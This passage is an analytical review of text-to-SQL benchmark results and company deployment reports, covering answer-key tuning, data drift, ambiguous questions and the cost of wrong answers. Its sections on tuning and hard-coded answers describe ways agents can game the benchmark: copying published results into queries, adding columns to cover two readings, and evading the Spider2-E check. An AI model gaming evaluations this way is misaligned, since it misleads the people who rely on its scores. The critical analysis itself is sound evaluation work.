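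Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 49.6% in Interfaze's test. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, scored 82.63% on the Snow track inside an agent from the payments company Paytm and 79.89% inside one from Ant Group. Interfaze's test used a different track with different SQL dialects, but models scored about the same on both tracks in XLANG Lab's tests. Roughly, newer models account for perhaps 25 to 30 points of the 67-point climb, and agents, tuning and changes to the test account for the rest.

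### Tuning to a public answer key

Developers can see which Spider 2.0 questions their system failed and change the system before they submit, whereas BIRD's hidden test set prevents this. XLANG Lab advises against training models on the published gold queries because doing so could make comparisons unfair. In April 2025 the lab released the ground-truth tables. Using them is a clear case of schema leakage. Developers who use them must declare it, and the lab leaves their systems out of the ranking.

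*AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning of this kind on the dbt track. AutoFyn is a program that builds and improves other agents without human help.

1. A group of language models proposes and builds changes to the agent.
2. The benchmark's evaluation program scores the new version and reports which tasks passed and which failed.
3. AutoFyn keeps the new version only if its score beats the best so far, and writes down what it learned.
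4. The next round starts with a fresh model session, which receives those notes, and the list of failures tells it where to look.

The resulting agent took first place. Its GitHub page, SignalPilot Labs' *SignalPilot Data Agent*, reports a score of 51.56%, 7.45 points ahead of the JetBrains agent that had led before. No whole number of successes out of 68 tasks gives 51.56%, but 33 out of 64 does, so the task set may have shrunk by four. The JetBrains score of 44.11% corresponds to 30 out of 68, so the lead may be as small as three tasks.

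Choosing the best of many versions can produce a lead of that size by itself. Suppose ten versions of an agent are equally good, and each solves 30 tasks on average with a standard deviation of two. The best of the ten will solve about 33, because the highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. AutoFyn may well have made real improvements, but a score on the tasks that guided the tuning can't distinguish them from the effect of selection. Hasan's team was more careful in the same report's experiment on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where grading began only after AutoFyn had finished.

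Direct tuning also has limits. AutoFyn had a verdict on every dbt task and still failed about half of them, so access to the answers does not guarantee a score of 90%. JetBrains' *#1 on Spider 2.0–DBT Benchmark* (2026) attributes its agent's largest gains to better context and a stricter workflow, both of which a company could use on its own projects.

Some methods adapt a system to the benchmark's databases without using the answers. Diamos and Farooqui (2025), in *Introducing Superalignment for Relational Databases*, explain how RelationalAI reached 64.35%, while the next best system scored 61.24%. A large model wrote and ran many queries on each database, and the company trained a much smaller model on a record of those queries. The large model took more than 180 candidate queries and over 15 hours on one question about cryptocurrency, which the small model could then answer in seconds.

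A business could do the same with its own database, and the approach tests a useful skill. But the small model had practised on the same question it then answered, so its score doesn't show how well it would answer a new question about the same data. Diamos and Farooqui report better first-attempt results on one BIRD database, which they interpret as a sign that the training generalises.

Agents can also adapt to the form of the expected answer. ReFoRCE first predicts which columns and rows the answer should have, then requires the model to follow that format. If a question asks for a number of counties, for example, the model must return one number instead of a table of unemployment rates. Users would welcome this. But ReFoRCE may also add columns when a term is ambiguous, and under a scoring rule that ignores extra columns, an agent can cover two readings of a question without losing points.

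### Data that changed after the answers

Spider 2.0's gold results were recorded at one point in time, but many of its databases are still being updated. Emergence AI, a company that sells systems for querying databases in ordinary language, examined all 32 Snow questions on which one of its own runs did not match the gold results. It blamed the benchmark for 28 of the mismatches and its own queries for four.

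- Data drift, meaning that the data had changed since the annotators recorded the answer, accounted for 20. A house price index had moved from 6.55 to 6.8, and a count of the oldest female users of an online shop from 465 to 467.
- Differences between database programs accounted for five. These questions came from BigQuery or SQLite, and Snowflake computes some functions differently or lacks them. A question about overtaking in Formula 1 has a gold result of 28, but the company's query returned 20 because of rounding at a boundary.
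- The data for three questions had gone, because the publishers had withdrawn it from Snowflake. These included map data for the Netherlands.

Emergence AI published a corrected version of the Snow track in its GitHub repository *Spider2-E*. It removed the 23 questions whose data had drifted or disappeared, leaving 524. For the five questions that depend on the database program, it added an accepted result. It also replaced a gold query whose answer rose by one every year because it computed people's ages from the current date.

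The company was judging its own system, and some of its verdicts are doubtful. It classed as "drift" a change from results by county to results by state, and an Ethereum balance with the opposite sign, which according to the repository may come from how the query adds up transactions. Both could be the system's mistakes. In another case of "drift", the data had never been on Snowflake. The five added results are outputs of the company's system. If the 32 mismatches were its only ones, the system matched 515 of the original 547 questions (94.1%) and would match 520 of 524 (99.2%) on the company's version.

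The withdrawn map data are not open to the same doubt, and drift in live data is easy to check. Both limit what a system can score by answering correctly from today's data. If all 28 verdicts are right, that limit is 519 of 547 questions, or 94.9%. Genloop's 96.7% corresponds to 529, so its system matched at least ten of the 28. Genloop's run came before Emergence AI's in late April 2026, so some of the data may still have matched then. Emergence AI may also have misjudged some of the cases, or Genloop's system may have adapted to the published results.

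### Answers written into the query

A query can match a gold result without reading the database. In the shop example, `SELECT 2;` returns the right answer to "How many customers ordered in 2025?" Emergence AI found one such case among its own system's 32 mismatches. In the typical form described in the repository, the query contains a list of codes, each paired with the long text to return for it. A system could have copied such a list from the published results, or worked it out in an earlier step and pasted it in.

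Spider2-E's evaluation program scores a query zero if it doesn't read from any table, or if it pairs at least two fixed values with fixed outputs of 20 characters or more. The company reports no known false alarms on the 547 original questions. But a hard-coded answer such as `SELECT 2 FROM orders LIMIT 1;` would pass, because the query names a table and the answer is short. The check also needs a query to inspect, whereas XLANG Lab recommends that agents based on Spider-Agent submit result files. Other leaderboard entries may also use hard-coded answers, but one case from one company doesn't show that the practice is common.

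### A faulty answer key and a 90% score

Jin and colleagues found errors in 76 (62.8%) of the Snow questions whose gold queries are public, yet Native mini matches the gold results on 494 of the track's 547 questions. Even if all 53 of its misses were among those 76 faulty questions, it matched the other 23. If the same error rate held for the whole track, about 340 questions would be faulty, and the system would have matched the gold results on at least 290 of them.

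Part of the explanation is that the evaluation program scores answers against stored results, not gold queries. The original Snow track has 1,544 stored results for 547 questions, or 2.8 per question, so a question with a wrong gold query can still have a correct result among the accepted ones. The stored results also may not match the current gold query. XLANG Lab revised the gold query for a question about the northernmost addresses in the United States, and one of the accepted results no longer fits it. Running the auditors' corrected queries and checking whether their output is among the accepted results would show how often a correct answer scores.

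The October 2025 corrections came after the audit, so they may have removed some of the 76 errors before the top systems ran. Repeating the audit on the current version would settle this. Corrections can also favour the leading systems if maintainers find errors mainly by checking answers that strong systems got "wrong". Emergence AI's five additions arose this way.

Ambiguous questions are harder to account for. Emergence AI counts 10 to 12 ambiguities in an average question, any of which could change the result. In a question about website visitors, for example, it is unclear what counts as a visit and which time zone sets the date. A system that had to guess 11 such points independently, and agreed with the annotators 97% of the time on each, would get 72% of the questions right. To reach 90%, it would have to agree about 99% of the time. So either the top systems have learned which readings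 the annotators chose, or most of these ambiguities rarely matter, because one reading is natural or several readings give the same result. Testing models that had not seen the answers could help show which explanation is right. If they chose the annotators' readings nearly as often as the top systems do, the readings would be natural ones.

Tuning to the published results would explain matches with wrong answers as well as ambiguous ones. The strongest test is the question about the withdrawn Dutch map data. No query can now return its gold result, so a system that still matched it would have taken the answer from somewhere else. The faulty weather question, whose swapped coordinates led to Ukraine, is a weaker test. A system that returned the Ukrainian weather would probably have learned the error, though it could have made the same mistake itself.

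For most purposes, new questions about the same databases, with unpublished answers, would be more informative. A system that still scored near 90% would have learned the databases, while a large drop in its score would mean it had adapted to the old questions. Testing it on new databases would then show how much of the skill transfers.

The closest thing to such a test so far is how these systems score on other benchmarks. Genloop reports 68.15% on LiveSQLBench, compared with 97% on Spider 2.0. On the LiveSQLBench tasks that only read data, it reports 162 correct out of 180. The 68.15% matches 184 correct out of the 270 tasks in LiveSQLBench's first release, which had been public since May 2025, so Genloop could have tuned its system to these questions too. ReFoRCE did far worse on BEAVER than on Spider 2.0. BEAVER's queries are about twice as long, which must account for some of that gap,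 but an agent that scores 63% on one enterprise benchmark can evidently score far lower on another.

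## Reports from deployed systems and tests with unclear questions

Benchmark annotators make sure that the database can answer each question, but employees who use a text-to-SQL system at work ask whatever they want to know, in their own words. In 2024, Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues argued in *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!* that text-to-SQL, also called NL2SQL, was far from solved. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025), which describes LinkedIn's own system, cites that paper on the difficulty of companies' large schemas and ambiguous questions.

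The top BIRD score has risen from about 65% at the start of 2024 to 82%. The first difficulty has eased, at least in some companies. Lian, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CoeusBI* that the system at the Chinese internet company Baidu picked the right tables and columns for at least 98% of real questions in each of four business lines. There is less sign of progress on the second difficulty.

### What four companies measured

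LinkedIn, which has millions of tables, has offered its employees a company-wide chatbot for writing queries since July 2024. Specialists from ten product areas wrote 133 test questions, 60% of which had more than one acceptable answer. Specialists then rated the chatbot's answers to 124 of the questions from one to five, where five means a fully correct query and four means small faults that a non-expert could easily fix, such as a wrong date filter.

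The specialists gave 53% of the answers a four or a five, so fewer than 53% were fully correct. The most common fault was a wrong filter, which appeared in 24% of the answers, while 4% had a wrong join. At about the same time, in April 2025, the top score was 76% on BIRD and 31% on Spider 2.0. In a separate test judged by a language model, 96% of the queries passed the database's validity check, but only 48% scored four or more.

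The chatbot has over 300 users a week, and about 20% of them come back the following week. Many of the others may have been disappointed, or most employees may need data only now and then. In a third of chat sessions, the user pasted code from the chatbot into the SQL editor. That doesn't show the code was right, since the user may correct it afterwards or never notice the fault. In a survey, 95% of users gave the chatbot's queries at least a pass. This doesn't contradict the specialists' 53%, because the survey's pass grade included queries that "require some modifications".

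Baidu's CoeusBI system serves thousands of employees a day. Lian's team tested it on 171 single questions from four business lines and on 62 short conversations. They compared each result with the gold query's result, and three database administrators reviewed the mismatches. A mismatched answer still counted as correct if at least two of them thought it met the user's intent. The team ran four other systems on the same questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the ordinary execution accuracy on BIRD's development set for comparison.

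| System | BIRD | Baidu, single questions | Baidu, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-SQL | 73.3 | 42.7 | 28.5 |
| CoeusBI | 71.4 | 86.5 | 83.3 |
| SiriusBI | 69.0 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| MAC-SQL | 60.1 | 59.1 | 43.8 |
| DIN-SQL | 59.7 | 28.7 | 16.0 |

XiYan-SQL was the best of the five on BIRD and the second worst on Baidu's single questions. The SQL dialect explains little of this, because XiYan-SQL's score rose only to 49.1% when the team moved the data to SQLite. A more likely reason is that CoeusBI had Baidu's own business definitions, while the other systems ran with roughly their published prompts. The comparison shows that BIRD scores poorly predicted how outside systems would do at Baidu, but because of this difference in setup, it can't show which system is better in general.

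CoeusBI's 86.5% is probably too high. The administrators reviewed only the mismatches, so their review could raise the score but never lower it, and their rules were generous. One question asks for yesterday's "interaction metrics", and the gold query adds up eight of them, including clicks, likes and comments. The paper counts any one of the eight as a correct answer, even though it may not be the one the user wanted.

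Lian and colleagues also ran the only randomised trial in these reports. For three weeks, 25 business analysts used CoeusBI and 25 kept their old tools. The CoeusBI group took 55.7% less time per query on average. The trial did not measure whether the answers were correct.

OpenAI has published the least. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes in detail the data agent that the company's employees use. The team tests it on questions about important company measures, each with a hand-written gold query. A grader checks both the SQL and the results, and allows differences such as harmless extra columns. The team reports no score. *OpenAI's new data agent skips the one thing* (Kerner, 2026) points out that the customer version, launched in September 2026, also came without an accuracy figure. An OpenAI manager told Kerner that everyone at the company can now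 answer their own data questions, but this describes who uses the agent, not how often its answers are right.

The highest figure comes from a vendor, CoreOps AI. Singh (2026), in *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization*, reports that people judged the values from its system correct for 94.3% of questions about a business's inventory. Over three months, 127 users sent the system 10,247 questions. It writes Python instead of SQL, but the task is the same for the user. The database has only 17 tables, and in 67% of cases the system could reuse or adapt its response to an earlier question. Repeated questions about a small database are much easier than LinkedIn's, which specialists wrote to test ten different parts of the business.

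### What users ask that benchmarks leave out

Many real questions are vague. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a university database to "List recent courses", when nothing in the database settles what counts as recent. OpenAI's agent asks the user to clarify such requests, and if the user doesn't reply, it uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days. It lists its assumptions with each answer, but this only protects users who read them. Xu and colleagues write that most questions are not clear enough to answer in one attempt, but they give no count.

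Other questions have no answer in the data. Someone who has never seen the university's schema might ask for the administrative staff of the engineering department, although the database covers only students, teachers and courses. The system should explain what is missing, but one that always returns a query might list the teachers instead. Singh's system turned away 3.2% of the questions it received because they had nothing to do with the database.

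Business terms often have a local meaning. At LinkedIn, "click-through rate" means different things to employees who work on notifications and those who work on search, so the company's chatbot starts from the user's place in the organisation chart. In Baidu's advertising business, "the PV of Baidu" means page views for Baidu as an advertiser. Baidu's specialists have also written the formula for daily active users into the system for all later queries to use, because a language model may leave out DISTINCT, as in the shop example.

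Users also ask follow-up questions. A Baidu employee asked for the number of short-video plays, then for the past seven days compared with the week before, and then for the same comparison using viewing time instead of plays. CoeusBI handles the later questions by editing a structured summary of the previous one. It first classifies each question as new or a follow-up, with about 98% accuracy. If it misclassifies a new question as a follow-up, it may search the wrong dataset and find a column with the same name but a different meaning. The query then runs but returns a wrong number. The interface displays the measures and groupings the system selected to help users notice such errors.

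### Tests built for unclear questions

Building on Floratou's paper, Sullutrone and colleagues define these problems formally. Let $f(q, D, K)$ be the set of queries that correctly answer question $q$ on database $D$ with background knowledge $K$, counting equivalent queries as one. The question is ambiguous if

$$|f(q, D, K)| \ge 2$$

and unanswerable if the set is empty. Ordinary benchmarks assume that it has exactly one member.

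Two earlier tests partly dropped that assumption. For *AMBROSIA* (2024), Saparina and Lapata had people write questions with several readings. A request for "professors and students in engineering", for example, may or may not limit the professors to engineering. *AMBROSIA* has no unanswerable questions, but *PRACTIQ* (2025), by Dong, Kumar and colleagues, has both ambiguous and unanswerable ones. The team created them by altering Spider's queries and schemas, and a language model then wrote a four-turn conversation around each question. Because the conversation is fixed in advance, the system under test never has to decide whether to ask the user anything.

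ABISS removes that limitation with a simulated user, a set of language models that answers whatever the system asks. Its 5,855 questions use databases from BIRD and Spider. Language models wrote and checked the questions. Two experts reviewed 130 of them and found that 91% belonged in their assigned category and 83% had correct SQL. The team tested nine open models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

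These models treated about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. On the BIRD databases, they answered 53.7% of the ambiguous questions correctly, and 64.6% when they were told what kind of problem each question had. When a model asked for clarification and received a relevant reply, its SQL scored on average within three points of its result when the meaning was stated from the start. So the models' main weakness was failing to notice that they should ask. More than half of the questions in ABISS are ambiguous by design, so it tests this skill but doesn't show how often real users are vague.

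*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also tests systems with a simulated user, whom they may ask a limited number of questions. It takes tasks from LiveSQLBench and makes them unclear, either with vague wording such as "elderly people" or by deleting a definition from the supplied knowledge base. Each of the 600 tasks in the full set has an unclear request and a follow-up that depends on it.

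1. A language model sorts each question into one of three types: it concerns a planned ambiguity, it is another reasonable question about the task, or it is improper, such as a request for the answer.
2. For the first two types, the simulator finds the relevant piece of the gold query and answers from that alone. It refuses the third.

Without this procedure, simulated users answered as many as 67% of the questions they should have refused. With it, the rate fell to as little as 2.7%. Huo's team also had human experts play the user for seven models on 100 tasks. Success rates with the humans and with the simulator had a correlation of 0.84, which is encouraging but based on only seven models.

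In October 2025, GPT-5 completed both the first request and the follow-up in 17.0% of tasks when it could plan its own steps, and in 8.7% when it had to follow a set conversation. Huo and colleagues found the follow-ups noticeably harder than the first requests. But a system receives the follow-up only if it gets the first request right. When GPT-5 planned its own steps, it succeeded on 29.2% of first requests, so it solved about 58% of the follow-ups it reached. Those were probably the easier tasks, but the figures don't show that follow-ups are inherently harder than first requests.

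*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, which are for Claude Opus 4.8. The study used only the first requests and kept only tasks that the model could solve once it had all the missing information. This left 171 of the 300 tasks in BIRD-Interact's smaller set and 225 of the 600 in the full set. On the 171, Opus scored 22.8% without asking anything and 74.3% when it could question the simulated user. Because of the selection, 74.3% is not comparable with GPT-5's scores. On the full set, Opus solved 67.1% of the selected tasks, or 25% of the original 600. The 25% is a lower limit, since Opus may have been able to solve some of the excluded tasks.

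The selection makes the effect of asking too few questions easier to see. On the 171 tasks, Opus asked 2.3 questions on average, although the tasks had an average of 3.6 ambiguities each. In 40.4% of the tasks, it got the right answer without asking about every ambiguity, either by guessing correctly or by finding the information in the database. In 17.0%, it left something unasked and got the answer wrong, which Li and colleagues call a "silent failure". Opus's accuracy was 64.9% when the team told it to ask two questions and 88.9% when they told it to ask ten. That is about 30 extra questions for every extra right answer, and few real users would put up with it.

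Li and colleagues instead made the model keep a list of its planned questions and stopped it from submitting a query until it had asked or deliberately dropped each one. On the 171 tasks, accuracy rose to 81.3% with 4.2 questions per task. On the 225 tasks, silent failures fell from 19.1% to 8.4%, but accuracy stayed at 67.1%. Users would have received as many wrong answers as before, but more of them would have come after the model had asked about everything it should have.

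The team also applied an extended version of PRACTIQ's method to Spider and produced 297 questions with about two ambiguities each. Opus scored 73.4% on these, and 76.1% with the list. It still failed about a quarter of the time, even though Spider's databases are small, its queries are short, and the user always replied.

### What a wrong answer costs

A user who can't read SQL can't check a query that runs but returns the wrong number. The shop manager who sees 3 instead of 2 will probably put 3 in a report. Xu and colleagues list joins that duplicate rows and careless handling of missing values among the errors that can "silently invalidate results". One of them, Emma Tang, told VentureBeat that the model is often overconfident that it has found the right table and goes straight to the analysis.

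About 24% of the LinkedIn chatbot's answers received a score of exactly three. These queries had the right tables and most of the right columns but did not answer the question, and finding the fault took substantial effort or specialist knowledge. The chatbot is meant mainly for people new to SQL.

Execution accuracy gives zero points for both a wrong answer and no answer, so a system loses nothing by guessing. Suppose two systems each receive 100 questions from the shop's staff.

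- System A answers all of them, 75 correctly and 25 wrongly.
- System B answers 70, of which 65 are right and 5 wrong, and passes the other 30 to an analyst.

On a leaderboard, A wins by 75% to 65%. For the shop, let a right answer be worth 1, the analyst's time that it saves. Passing a question on is worth 0, because the analyst would have had to answer it anyway. A wrong answer that nobody notices costs $c$. The value of $R$ right and $W$ wrong answers is then

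$$V = R - cW$$

| Cost of a wrong answer ($c$) | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 55 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 |

B is more useful than A when the loss from a wrong answer is more than half the saving from a right one. At $c = 3$, the shop would do equally well with A or with no system.

The same reasoning gives a rule for single questions. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering is worthwhile only when $p - (1-p)c > 0$, or

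$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

For $c = 2$, the system should answer only if it is at least two-thirds sure. B declined 30 questions, and A got only 10 of them right, so B was correct to decline them.

B's advantage depends on choosing the right questions to decline. If A declined 30 questions at random, it would average 52.5 right answers and 17.5 wrong ones. At $c = 2$ its score would be 17.5, less than the 25 it gets from answering everything. The ABISS results suggest that current models are not very good at choosing which questions to decline, since they missed about half of the ambiguous ones. A leaderboard that reported wrong answers and declined questions separately would give developers a reason to improve this.

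### How far deployment and the leaderboards agree

All four deployment reports come from the companies that built the systems, and a company with a disappointing result has little reason to publish it. The reported figures also shouldn't be used to rank the companies, because the standards and tasks differ. LinkedIn's 53% includes queries with small faults, Baidu's 86.5% includes answers that two of three administrators found acceptable, and Singh's 94.3% is for a system with far fewer tables to choose from.

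The systems also depend on material that people prepared for them. LinkedIn's chatbot scored 9% with only table schemas and 49% with descriptions, example queries and groupings of tables by team. Example queries accounted for 25 of the 40 points gained. Baidu's system uses fixed formulas, and staff write the correct query when it fails, which helps to improve it later. OpenAI's agent uses descriptions written by the company's specialists and saved corrections from users.

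Supplied knowledge and the steps around the model accounted for much of the gain in deployment, as they did on the public benchmarks. But BIRD supplies the right fact with each question, while a company's system has to find it.

Results from deployed systems differ from the leaderboards on which systems are best, as Baidu's comparison illustrates, and on how much room for improvement is left. Top scores on BIRD and Spider 2.0 suggest that strong systems now get at least four questions in five right, whereas LinkedIn's specialists found serious faults in almost half of its chatbot's answers. But the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer one might do much better. None of the four companies has published results for the same questions with successive models. Rerunning LinkedIn's 133 questions with a current model and the same specialists as judges would directly test whether the leaderboard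 gains since GPT-4o have brought its users better answers.
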